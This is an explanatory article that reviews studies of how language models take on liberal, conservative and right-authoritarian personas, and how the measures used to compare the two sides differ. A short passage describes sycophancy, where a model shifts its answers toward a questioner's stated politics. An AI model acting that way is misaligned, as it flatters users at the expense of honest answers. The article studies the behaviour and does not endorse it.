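# Why language models take on some political personas more readily than others

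## How a model is given a political side and how its movement is measured

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. A user or developer can tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. When that person is a conservative, a socialist or a party supporter, the model takes on a political persona. Social scientists use such personas to simulate survey respondents, and companies use similar instructions to fit an assistant to its users. Both uses work less well if the model plays one side more readily or more faithfully than the other.

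Two studies have found that language models take on some political personas more readily than others, but their findings point in opposite directions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) compared models built from the same starting point and found that those trained on human feedback voiced assigned stances more reliably, especially stances that American liberals tend to hold. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a political label to adopt and found that "right-authoritarian" moved them further than "left-libertarian" in most comparisons. The findings may still be compatible, because the two teams supplied the political side differently, asked for different kinds of answer and computed different quantities.

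### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example requests paired with good answers.

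Preference training comes next and uses judgements about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements so that it can score any answer, then adjust the assistant until its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Liu and colleagues could compare the methods because Meta's base model, Llama 2, has been developed into assistants with each of them. The Tulu 2 models come in SFT and DPO versions, and Llama 2-Chat was trained with RLHF. But Llama 2-Chat learned from different data than the Tulu models did, so a gap between them may reflect the data as well as the method.

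*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) lists three groups who influence a model at different points in this process, namely the internet users who write the training text, the crowdworkers who give feedback and the model's designers. The proposed causes of a political asymmetry divide in much the same way. The pretraining text may contain more, or richer, examples of one side's speech, so that the model imitates that side better. The raters may prefer one side's positions or manner of writing, and the reward model would then pass that preference on to the model. Or the developers' safety training, meant to prevent hateful or partisan output, may suppress more of what one side's persona would be expected to write.

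### Three kinds of political cue

"Answer as a conservative" is a persona prompt, an instruction to play a role. Santurkar and colleagues used the simplest form, which tells the model to pretend to be a Democrat. Bernardelle and colleagues added two-word political labels to short descriptions of invented characters, one of them a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, replaced the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets before a conversation begins, with 70 to 250 words of ideology in the second person ("You believe..."), at three levels of intensity. The amount of detail probably matters, because a bare label leaves the model to infer what a right-authoritarian thinks about taxes or marriage, whereas a long description supplies much of that content.

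A user who writes "I am a conservative" describes themselves without instructing the model to do anything. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) puts a single sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." If the answers then move to the right, the model is accommodating the questioner, which much of the literature calls sycophancy. The same movement counts as competence under a persona prompt, which asks for it, but looks more like a fault here because the user only stated their own politics.

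The two cues can overlap. When a questioner says they are conservative, a model may take this as an indirect request for conservative answers. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly happens to some extent, but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation. A statement of party membership can also work as a persona prompt without an instruction, if it comes from the respondent the model is answering as. This is the case in two of the formats that Santurkar and colleagues used, where the prompt already contains either a survey question about the respondent's identity with its answer, or a short biographical reply.

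The third kind of cue is a specific stance to argue for. Liu and colleagues combined a demographic with a position, such as a political liberal who supports increased military spending, and asked for statements that this person would agree with. The prompt supplies the view, so the model does not have to infer it from the demographic. The study counted a stance as liberal if survey data showed that liberals held it much more often than conservatives did. The greater success with liberal stances therefore concerns arguing particular claims, and does not establish that the word "liberal" moves a model further than the word "conservative".

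### Two questionnaires

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is a public online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) counts 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society and the rest on the nation and the world, religion and sex. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each proposition, but there is no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Both axes run from −10 to +10, according to My Democracy School's *The Political Compass* (2022). The test's publisher, The Political Compass, added the social axis because it regards left and right as "essentially a measure of economics".

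The test is popular with researchers but has known weaknesses, including unequal numbers of left-coded and right-coded statements. The name of its social axis may also be misleading. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on three political quizzes. The PCT's social axis correlated at 0.72 with another quiz's measure of cultural progressivism and at only 0.03 with its measure of attitudes to authority. A model that moves "toward authoritarianism" on the PCT may therefore be expressing traditional views on family and religion more than support for a strong state.

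Bućan and colleagues used a questionnaire similar to the PCT, a 70-item test of the 8values type with a neutral option and four axes scored from 0 to 100. On its economic axis, 100 is the left end. Ten points is a tenth of that axis but half of the PCT's scale, so raw shifts on the two tests are not directly comparable.

The other main instrument is real opinion polls. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly surveys a standing group of US adults called the American Trends Panel. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 of these polls, together with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They recorded the probability that a model assigns to each answer option and compared this spread of opinion with that of a group such as Democrats.

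Their yardstick is the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least total movement needed to turn one spread of answers into the other, counting how far along the answer scale each bit of probability has to travel. Suppose every member of a group picks the first of four ordered options, "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on the second option is one step away, and a model that puts it all on the fourth, "not at all", is three steps away. For a question with N options, alignment is

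alignment = 1 − WD / (N − 1),

averaged over all questions, so the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

Political compass tests and OpinionQA set different standards for how well a model imitates a conservative. Studies that use a compass often treat its edge as the target, so the most extreme persona scores best. OpinionQA compares the model with actual conservatives, who disagree among themselves, so a model that gives the stereotyped answer every time will not match their spread of answers. However, OpinionQA covers only the United States, with answers from 2017 to 2021.

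### Forced choices and open-ended answers

Questionnaires need one option per question, and models do not always choose one. Röttger and colleagues found that ten of twelve earlier PCT studies had used prompts that pressed the model to choose. When they offered ten models the options without any pressure, four gave no valid answers, and the model that gave them most often did so 75.8% of the time. In a sample of the invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion in 95% and set out arguments for both sides in 63%. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the propositions instead of for its "perspective" moved it from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) on the compass, further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's own 2020 chart. The models date from 2023, but the problem comes from the questionnaire format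 as much as from the models.

Neutral answers affect the baseline most, because a model with no assigned side has a reason to hedge that a persona removes. Bućan and colleagues recorded neutral answers to 38% of questions at baseline and to 2% under their most radical economic-left persona. Some of the ideological movement a study records is therefore a change from hedging to taking a side. A questionnaire with no neutral option hides this change because the model has to pick a side even at baseline.

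Open-ended answers are closer to how people use these systems, but someone has to decide which stance each answer supports. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 for this and checked its labels against human labels on 1,200 statements. The agreement was high (an F1 score of 96.3%, where 100% is a perfect match). But when they compared formats, a model was easier to steer toward the stance it had picked in the multiple-choice version only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. This is a good reason not to assume that a result from one format holds in the other.

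### Four measures of movement

Let *b* be the baseline, meaning the model's position with no persona, *p* its position under the persona, and *t* the persona's target, all on one axis. Then:

- displacement = |*p* − *b*|
- remaining distance = |*t* − *p*|
- share of available distance = |*p* − *b*| / |*t* − *b*|, when the model moves toward the target
- success rate = 100 × (statements that support the assigned stance) / (all statements generated)

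Bućan and colleagues report the first two and call the second "proximity", where lower values mean closer. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In it, a model starts at 30 on an axis from 0 (left) to 100 (right).

| | Left persona | Right persona | Which side looks easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 100 | |
| Position under the persona | 10 | 80 | |
| Displacement | 20 | 50 | Right |
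| Remaining distance | 10 | 20 | Left |
| Share of available distance | 67% | 71% | Neither, or the right by a little |

The model is the same in every row, but it appears to move more easily to the right if a study reports displacement and to play the left more faithfully if the study reports remaining distance. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a model covers the same fraction *f* of the way to either end. Its displacement is 70*f* to the right and 30*f* to the left, and its remaining distance is 70(1 − *f*) on the right and 30(1 − *f*) on the left. An even-handed model with a left-of-centre baseline therefore shows both asymmetries at once, unless *f* is 0 or 1.

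The share of available distance corrects for the starting point, but when the baseline is very close to the target, the denominator is tiny and a trivial change becomes a huge percentage. The measure also depends on the chosen target. If the targets are the positions of ordinary liberals and conservatives, say 20 and 80, the right persona in the example lands exactly on its target, while the left persona overshoots by 10 and covers 200% of the available distance. The left persona now has the larger remaining distance, which reverses the earlier ranking on that measure.

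Published indices need to be read carefully for the same reason. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) defines "steering capacity" as the distance from the baseline to the extreme, which is the denominator of the share, but its steerability index divides by the length of the whole scale. In the example, the index is 0.20 for the left and 0.50 for the right, which ranks the two sides in the same order as displacement. In studies with two axes, displacement can also include movement unrelated to the persona. Bućan and colleagues measure it as a straight line across the economic and social plane, while the target of an economic persona lies on the economic axis alone. A model that drifts toward tradition when told to favour free markets therefore gains displacement without getting any closer to its target.

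Success rate doesn't measure how far the model moved. A timid statement counts as much as a furious one if both support the stance. The rate also has no baseline, so a high score may partly reflect what the model would have written anyway. Two stances can both reach 95% even if the model moved much further for one of them.

The off-centre baseline in the example is realistic. Sakhawat and colleagues placed 96.3% of the models they audited in the libertarian-left quadrant of the PCT, and all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left on both the PCT and the Pew questions. Studies also define the baseline differently. Törnberg and Schimmel use the model's answers to the bare questions, while Bernardelle and colleagues use the positions that their invented characters take before any political label is added. Those positions may differ from the model's answers when it plays no character.

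## 2022 to mid-2024: preference training favours liberal stances

The first evidence that preference training affects a model's politics came from models that had not been given a persona. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write test statements and recorded how other models responded. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, RLHF often led to stronger political views, which were typically left-wing on subjects such as gun rights. Developers, however, encourage assistants trained on human feedback to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. The public had not answered the model-written statements, so the researchers could not tell which people the trained models had come to resemble.

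### Base models and trained models on OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues could make that comparison in 2023 because OpinionQA pairs each question with the answers of real survey respondents. They first tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without any persona. Four were base models, and five had further training on example answers or human feedback. In the alignment scores below, 1 means that the model exactly reproduces a group's spread of answers.

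| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| AI21 j1-grande (base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (human feedback) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

OpenAI's base model matched conservatives and liberals equally well. Its RLHF model matched both groups less well, but the match fell by 0.090 for conservatives and only 0.053 for liberals, so the RLHF model matched liberals better than conservatives. AI21's trained model differed much less from its base model, so human feedback does not always have an effect this large.

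The general decline occurred because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It put nearly all its probability on approving of Joe Biden, for example, while actual Democrats disagree about him. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answers instead of the full range of that group's answers, it came close to liberals and moderates. They describe the result as almost a caricature of those groups. The groups that OpenAI's trained models matched best also resembled the mostly young, college-educated raters OpenAI had described. On religion, however, text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives.

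The researchers then tried persona prompts for 22 groups on 500 of the most contentious questions. For each question, they tried all three of their formats and kept whichever brought the model closest to the group. This is generous to the models, since a user cannot know in advance which format will work best on a question. Most models did move closer to the assigned group, but the improvement was modest and about the same for every group. A model that matched liberals better than conservatives without a persona therefore generally still did so when prompted to play each group.

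Later researchers have questioned the questionnaire format more than the results. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether models that lean one way in multiple-choice answers would also do so in free text, and later comparisons of formats by Röttger and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues give reason not to assume they would.

### ChatGPT as Democrat and Republican

In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) measured ChatGPT's baseline political leaning by comparing its own answers to the PCT with those it gave as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They put the 62 propositions to the model 100 times, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

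Across the propositions, the baseline answers correlated at 0.96 with the Democrat's and at −0.12 with the Republican's, though the −0.12 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The baseline also correlated at 0.97 with the answers of a supporter of Lula, the left-wing Brazilian politician, and at 0.98 with those of a British Labour Party supporter. A "radical Republican" persona gave answers close to the opposite of the baseline, with a correlation of −0.86.

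A correlation measures whether two sets of answers follow the same pattern, not how far apart they are, but the article also gives the mean answers to ten of the propositions. On these ten, the Democrat's answers differed from the baseline by an average of 0.23 points and the Republican's by 0.73. The Republican persona moved the answers about three times as far because the baseline was already close to the Democrat's answers. The ten are not a random sample, since Motoki and colleagues chose the propositions on which the baseline varied most and least. Still, the study, best known for reporting a left-wing bias, already showed the larger movement under right-wing personas that later became a finding in its own right.

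The accuracy of the Republican persona is harder to judge. Its positions on the compass clustered nearer the centre than the Democrat persona's did. The model may have made its Republican too moderate or its Democrat too extreme, and the study had no answers from actual Democrats and Republicans that could show which.

This was one of several objections that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*. They also argued that the team had tested text-davinci-003 rather than a model used in ChatGPT. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, described the model only as "version 3.5", which doesn't settle the dispute because OpenAI used the label GPT-3.5 for several models, including text-davinci-003. When Narayanan and Kapoor put the same propositions to ChatGPT without forcing a choice, GPT-3.5 declined to give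 an opinion on 53% of them and GPT-4 on 84%.

The most damaging objection is to the prompt, which asked for the model's own choice, the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's choice in a single reply, in that order. When Colin Fraser, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, reversed the order of the two parties, the model's own choices matched the Republican's most of the time. If that is right, much of the 0.96 reflects which party the prompt listed first, and the threefold difference in movement is equally suspect. Fraser also found strong signs that the model stopped following the task partway through the long list and gave every remaining proposition the same answer.

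In a follow-up, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) replaced the self-comparison with survey data. They asked GPT-4 to answer 19 Pew questions as an average American and compared its answers with those of actual respondents. Real average Americans already resembled left-wing respondents more than right-wing ones, but GPT-4's average American did so more strongly. The slope relating its answers to those of left-wing respondents was 0.75, against 0.45 for the real average. Although 19 questions is a small set, this evidence is better than the 2023 correlations because it compares the model with real people. It also shows that a persona with no party can lean too far left. When GPT-4 wrote free text, the lean varied by subject, and on American military supremacy its average view was closer to its right-wing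 one.

### Sixty stances and seven models

In May 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can argue a position on request in its own words, which none of this earlier work had done. Their study is the main source for the claim that preference training helps liberal stances most.

They took twenty stances each on politics, race and gender from four Pew surveys. They built each pair of opposing stances from the two extreme answers to a question, such as whether greater acceptance of transgender people is "very good" or "very bad" for society. They favoured questions that divided the relevant groups sharply, and dropped stances that fewer than 25% or more than 75% of respondents agreed with.

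Each stance then appeared in five versions. One gave the stance alone, and the other four added one of two opposing demographics (liberal or conservative, for the political stances), either before or after the stance. For each version of the 60 stances, seven models each had to write 50 statements that the person described would agree with but others would not, which gave 105,000 statements in total. GPT-4 then judged which of the two opposing stances each statement was more likely to support.

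Six of the seven models were Tulu 2 and Llama 2-Chat assistants, with two sizes for each training method. The seventh was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which Liu and colleagues left out of the comparison of training methods because it had no SFT or DPO version. When the prompt gave only a stance, the mean success rate was 81.1% for SFT, 87.8% for DPO and 90.3% for RLHF. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to a general improvement in following instructions. They also report that the RLHF models did better with stances typical of liberals than of conservatives, and better with stances typical of women than of men.

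Their appendix gives a success rate for each stance, from which it is possible to see how large the political difference was. Averaging the ten liberal and the ten conservative stances on politics gives:

| Training | Liberal stances | Conservative stances |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (Tulu 2) | 78.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO (Tulu 2) | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| RLHF (Llama 2-Chat) | 89.4% | 85.8% |

The appendix describes these as rates for the stance alone, but they match the average of all five versions of each persona, so they probably include the demographic labels.

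Before preference training, conservative stances were easier for the models by nearly four points. They were still slightly easier after DPO, and only the RLHF models did better with liberal stances, by under four points. But preference training improved results more on liberal stances. Compared with SFT, the RLHF models gained 11.0 points on liberal stances and 3.7 on conservative ones. The DPO models gained 5.9 and 4.0, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance with ten stances per side.

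The gains from SFT to RLHF also vary a great deal between issues:

| Issue | Gain for the liberal stance | Gain for the conservative stance |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of transgender people | +15.5 | +1.4 |
| Same-sex marriage | +15.4 | 0.0 |
| Falling white share of the population | +13.8 | +0.2 |
| Government help for people in need | +12.8 | +0.2 |
| Illegal immigration | +10.2 | −4.2 |
| Whether the US is superior to all other countries | +16.8 | +11.2 |
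| Size of the military | +8.8 | +8.8 |
| Joe Biden's performance as president | +8.6 | +10.2 |
| Size of government | +4.2 | +4.0 |
| Whether the Democratic Party represents them | +4.0 | +5.2 |

The first five issues account for almost the whole difference between the sides. On the military, Biden, the size of government and the Democratic Party, the conservative stance gained about as much as the liberal one. (The liberal figures for transgender acceptance also appear in the appendix beside an unrelated stance on women in leadership, which may be a copying error, but leaving them out barely changes the averages.)

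RLHF made the models worse at arguing the conservative side on only one of the first five issues, border security. On the other four, they improved only at arguing the liberal side. The conservative stance on welfare had little room to improve, because the SFT models already succeeded with it 90.6% of the time. The stance against same-sex marriage had more room but stayed at 76.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that controversial social stances like this one explain most of the trend. RLHF made the models much better at arguing for a larger military or a stronger claim of American superiority, so it is misleading to say that it made conservatism in general harder to voice.

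### Personas that go against type

Liu and colleagues also studied personas whose parts do not usually go together. They call a persona congruous if belonging to the demographic makes a survey respondent more likely to hold the stance, as with a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. A persona is incongruous if belonging to the demographic makes the stance less likely, as with a liberal who wants a much larger military. Incongruous views are common among real people. Using Pew data, they calculate that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

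Models were less successful with incongruous personas by an average of 9.7 points. That average conceals a large difference between subjects:

| Subject | Stance alone | Congruous | Incongruous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 |

The prompt states the required position in every case, so a model that followed only that position would score the same in all three conditions. Adding a fitting political label to a stance raised scores by less than a point, partly because they were already near the maximum. Adding a label that didn't fit lowered them by almost 16 points. The models seem to have associated the word "liberal" or "conservative" with a set of typical opinions, which sometimes overrode the opinion in the prompt.

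Even GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that followed instructions best, successfully argued as congruous political personas 100% of the time but as incongruous ones only 83.5% of the time. It showed almost no such gap for personas based on race or gender. The political gap was largest in the smaller Tulu SFT model, which scored 90.0% on congruous personas and 63.8% on incongruous ones. Preference training narrowed the gap only slightly, from an average of about 18 points in the SFT models to about 15 in the RLHF models.

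Incongruous personas help compare left and right because they separate the effect of a label from that of a stance. If "conservative" pulled a model toward the opinions typical of its side more strongly than "liberal" did, the scores for incongruous personas would show it. But the published averages combine the two labels, so they show only that political labels have a strong pull, not which label's is stronger.

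A high success rate is also a poor measure of how rich the portrayal is. Liu and colleagues measured how much statements from the same prompt differed in meaning. On their scale, where higher values mean more variety, the Tulu SFT models scored 0.52 to 0.54, Llama 2-Chat 0.35 to 0.42 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.19. The models that voiced assigned stances most reliably were also the most repetitive. Santurkar and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in survey answers, where RLHF replaced a group's spread of opinion with its most common view.

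### How far the 2024 result reaches

The study compares assistants only with each other, not with a base model, so it cannot show whether the small conservative advantage under SFT came from the pretraining text or from instruction tuning. It also cannot show how a base model would have performed with the same personas, which matters for any claim that preference training created the asymmetry.

Llama 2-Chat's larger liberal gains may also come from Meta's training data rather than from RLHF itself, because Tulu 2 learned from different data. Comparing the SFT and DPO versions of Tulu 2 is a fairer test because they belong to the same model family. In that comparison, liberal stances gained only two points more than conservative ones, and on same-sex marriage the conservative stance gained more (4.8 points against 2.8). The evidence therefore points more to something particular to Llama 2-Chat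 than to preference training in general.

A third difficulty is that several of the conservative stances that failed to improve express disapproval of a minority or of its growing acceptance, and none of the liberal stances does so in the same way. A model that avoids disparaging any group would look biased against conservatives on these items, even if it had no objection to conservative views on tax or defence. Distinguishing this avoidance from political bias would require liberal stances that are equally likely to offend, and the Pew questions include few.

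The check on GPT-4 as a judge also has a gap. GPT-4 agreed closely with human labels overall, but the human-labelled sample left out statements from the Tulu SFT models because these sometimes strayed from the subject. The study measures every gain against these models, and their scores could be too high or too low if GPT-4 handled their vaguer statements differently from clear ones. Agreement was lowest on the path to citizenship, with an F1 of 87.6%. In one example, a statement supported citizenship but demanded a background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 attributed it to the supporter of citizenship, while the human annotators attributed it to the supporter of stricter enforcement. One example cannot show how often this happened, but such errors would inflate the liberal side's score on immigration.

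Models' multiple-choice answers matched the stances they argued more easily only 51.5% of the time, close to chance, which also counts against predicting the easier direction from a baseline lean. The probability that a model chose an answer explained only 1.8% of the variation in its success at arguing the matching stance (R² = 0.018). The relationship may be weak partly because most success scores lay between 70% and 100%, which left little variation to explain. But a baseline lean with a large effect on this task should still have shown up.

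Bernardelle and colleagues later reported larger shifts toward right-authoritarian personas. This finding does not overturn the 2024 result, because it concerns how far models moved rather than how often they succeeded in adopting a persona. It does show that models do not follow left-wing instructions more readily on every measure.

### Partisans who drift during a debate

A model can voice a conservative position in a single statement, but in a simulated conversation it has to maintain that position while other speakers disagree. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could do this by having them debate each other as Republicans and Democrats.

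They generated life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, each including the character's position on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debate participant, given only the instruction "You are an American", served as the model's baseline. Before the debate and after every round, each participant rated how serious the problem under debate was from 0 to 10. Participants could not see their own earlier ratings or anyone else's. The main results come from a version of GPT-3.5, and two smaller open models behaved similarly.

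The default American's position hardly changed, while both partisans moved toward it. On three of the four topics, the default leaned Democratic, so the Republicans moved much further from their initial position. On illegal immigration, the default did not lean Democratic, and both sides moved toward the middle. Most of the movement happened in the first round.

The partisans drifted in the same direction even when the default American was absent. Republicans who talked only to other Republicans also became more moderate, as did Democrats who talked only to other Democrats. Politeness might explain why opponents compromise, but it does not fit these results. Real people tend to become more extreme when they talk only to those who share their politics. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which all-Labour and all-Conservative groups became more polarised after discussing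 government policy.

The researchers then changed the baseline directly, which is stronger evidence than the drift alone. They asked a simulated Republican 100 broad political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the open model Mistral 7B on the resulting 2,000 answers. The default American's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how much of the model the training could alter. Adding DPO lowered it to 0.4. When the original partisans debated again with the same life stories, their positions on climate change and immigration had also shifted toward the Republican side. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. The drift therefore depends on the underlying model and not only on the debate's setup.

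The ratings only measure how serious a character considers a problem, not which policy it supports. Taubenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may not fully reflect what a character says in the debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) varied the model, the characters' gender and the political make-up of the group. Gender affected the characters' political attitudes most when they knew the gender of the others, which suggests that movement in a debate can come partly from who else is taking part, and not only from the baseline.

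Differences between the tasks may explain why the debates seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that baseline answers hardly predict which stance is easier to argue. Liu and colleagues stated the required position and asked for one sentence at a time, which left the model little opportunity to drift. In the debates, the life story stayed in the prompt, but the conversation around it kept growing, and the ratings could show a gradual retreat that a judge choosing between two opposing stances would miss. A left-leaning baseline may therefore do little to stop a model from voicing a conservative view when asked, but still make it harder for the model to hold that view through a long exchange.

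## Late 2024 to 2025: larger shifts toward right-authoritarian personas

Liu and colleagues told models which view to argue. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (December 2024), Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues gave four small open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) only a political label and measured how far it moved them on the PCT.

The characters came from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic persona descriptions. Language models created them by inferring what sort of person a web text suggested, then inventing others connected to that person. One entry is "a Brazilian parent who advocates for shows with strong female protagonists". Each model took the whole test as each of 200,000 characters, giving 12.4 million answers per model. It then repeated the test with "right authoritarian" added to every description, and again with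 "left libertarian".

The table gives the average shift, in PCT points, from the baseline of unlabelled characters. Positive numbers are shifts toward the economic right or social authoritarianism.

| Model | Right label: economic | Right label: social | Left label: economic | Left label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.18 | +2.26 | −2.18 | −1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19 | +3.20 | +0.16 | +0.68 |
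| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.29 | +2.44 | −0.15 | +0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60 | +1.13 | −1.99 | −1.27 |

The abstract reports significant shifts toward the right-authoritarian corner and more limited shifts toward the left-libertarian corner. Llama and Qwen fit this pattern well, but Mistral and Zephyr moved slightly further under the left label. Mistral moved 2.7 points under the left label and 2.5 under the right, measured as straight-line distance across both axes, and Zephyr moved 2.4 and 2.0.

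The asymmetry in this study therefore comes from two models that hardly responded to "left libertarian" and even drifted slightly toward authoritarianism. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the models shift less in the left-libertarian direction because they already lean that way. This could explain a small shift, but not the drift toward authoritarianism.

### Seven models and new labels

In August 2025, Bernardelle and colleagues followed up with a larger study. They kept the four small models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and added three with at least 70 billion. They changed the labels to "right leaning authoritarian" and "left leaning libertarian". The software blocked every output except the test's four answer options, so a model could not refuse or hedge, even if it would have done so in conversation.

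| Model | Right label: economic | Right label: social | Left label: economic | Left label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
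| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

Measured by straight-line distance, the three large models moved three to four times as far under the right label as under the left one. Across the seven models and two axes, the right label produced the larger shift in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception is the small Qwen model's economic score, which the left label moved 2.83 points to the right.

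Larger models generally shifted further under the right-authoritarian label, though not on every axis. The small version of Qwen shifted by one to two points, and the large version by five to seven. Llama 3.1's social shift also grew with size, but its economic shift was almost the same in both versions.

The labels also changed how much the characters differed from one another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average character was 1.45 points from the group's centre without a label, 0.74 with the left label and 2.28 with the right label. With the left label, characters with very different jobs and interests gave nearly the same answers. The right label moved some characters much further than others.

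Neither study tested right-libertarian or left-authoritarian personas, so the results cannot separate the effect of left or right from the effect of an attitude to authority. In the large models, the right-authoritarian label moved the social score more than the economic score, which suggests that "authoritarian" had more effect than "right leaning". Few conservatives would call themselves authoritarians, so these figures are weak evidence of how a model plays an ordinary conservative.

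In their original abstract, Bernardelle and colleagues stated without qualification that models respond more strongly to right-authoritarian labels and that larger models are more susceptible to labels. In a later revision, they write that the asymmetry "is not universal" and that they tested too few models to draw broad conclusions about size. They add that large and small versions of a model may differ in their later training as well as in parameter count.

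The revision also rightly gives less weight to the significance tests. With 200,000 characters, almost any difference is statistically significant. But the characters are not independent evidence about language models in general, and the sample for conclusions about those is seven models from four families.

### How much room the models had

Comparing the shifts as shares of the distance available would correct for the models' left-leaning baseline. But Bernardelle and colleagues plot the average starting positions without giving their coordinates, so the shares can only be calculated for assumed starting points.

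Take the economic shifts of Llama 3.1 70B, with the two ends of the axis as targets. If the unlabelled characters started at −3 on average, the right label covered 36% of the distance available to it (4.67 of 13 points) and the left label 15% (1.02 of 7 points). If they started at −8, the figures are 26% and 51%, and the left label looks stronger. The two shares are equal when the baseline is

−10 × (R − L) / (R + L),

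where R and L are the sizes of the shifts under the right and left labels. For the large models this gives:

| Model | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −5.2 | −4.9 |

The right label covered a larger distance than the left label. It also covered a larger share if the characters started nearer the centre than these values, but a smaller share if they started further left.

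Some tests do place models that far left. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2026) put Llama 3.3 70B at −0.92 on the economic axis and −0.81 on the social axis, on a scale from −1 to +1. But it tested the model without a character and let it only agree or disagree, and the lack of milder answers makes scores more extreme. In the four-model study, the characters' average position also differed from the model's own. Starting position may therefore account for part or all of the asymmetry. Researchers examined this possibility more directly in 2026.

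### Left-leaning libertarians who favour free markets

Mistral, Zephyr and the small Qwen model all became more libertarian on the social axis when they played left-leaning libertarians, but they moved right on the economic axis. Qwen moved further right in this role than it did as a right-leaning authoritarian.

The three models may have taken "libertarian" in its usual American sense of favouring free markets and a small state. The PCT uses the word only for one end of its social axis. The American sense would move a model right on economics and toward personal liberty on social questions, which is how all three moved.

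Neither study tested this interpretation, but it fits better than the explanation in the larger study's first version, that small models lack the capacity to reflect economic nuance. A model that missed the economic part of the label should have left its characters roughly where they were, but Qwen's moved by nearly three points, and fairly uniformly (the standard deviation of the shift was 1.04). Capacity may still matter in another way, since all three large models combined "left leaning" with "libertarian" as the researchers intended.

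The four-model study complicates this reading. Its left label also contained the word "libertarian", yet Mistral and Zephyr moved about two points to the economic left. Under the new label they moved right, so their economic shifts differed by about three points between the studies, as did Qwen's.

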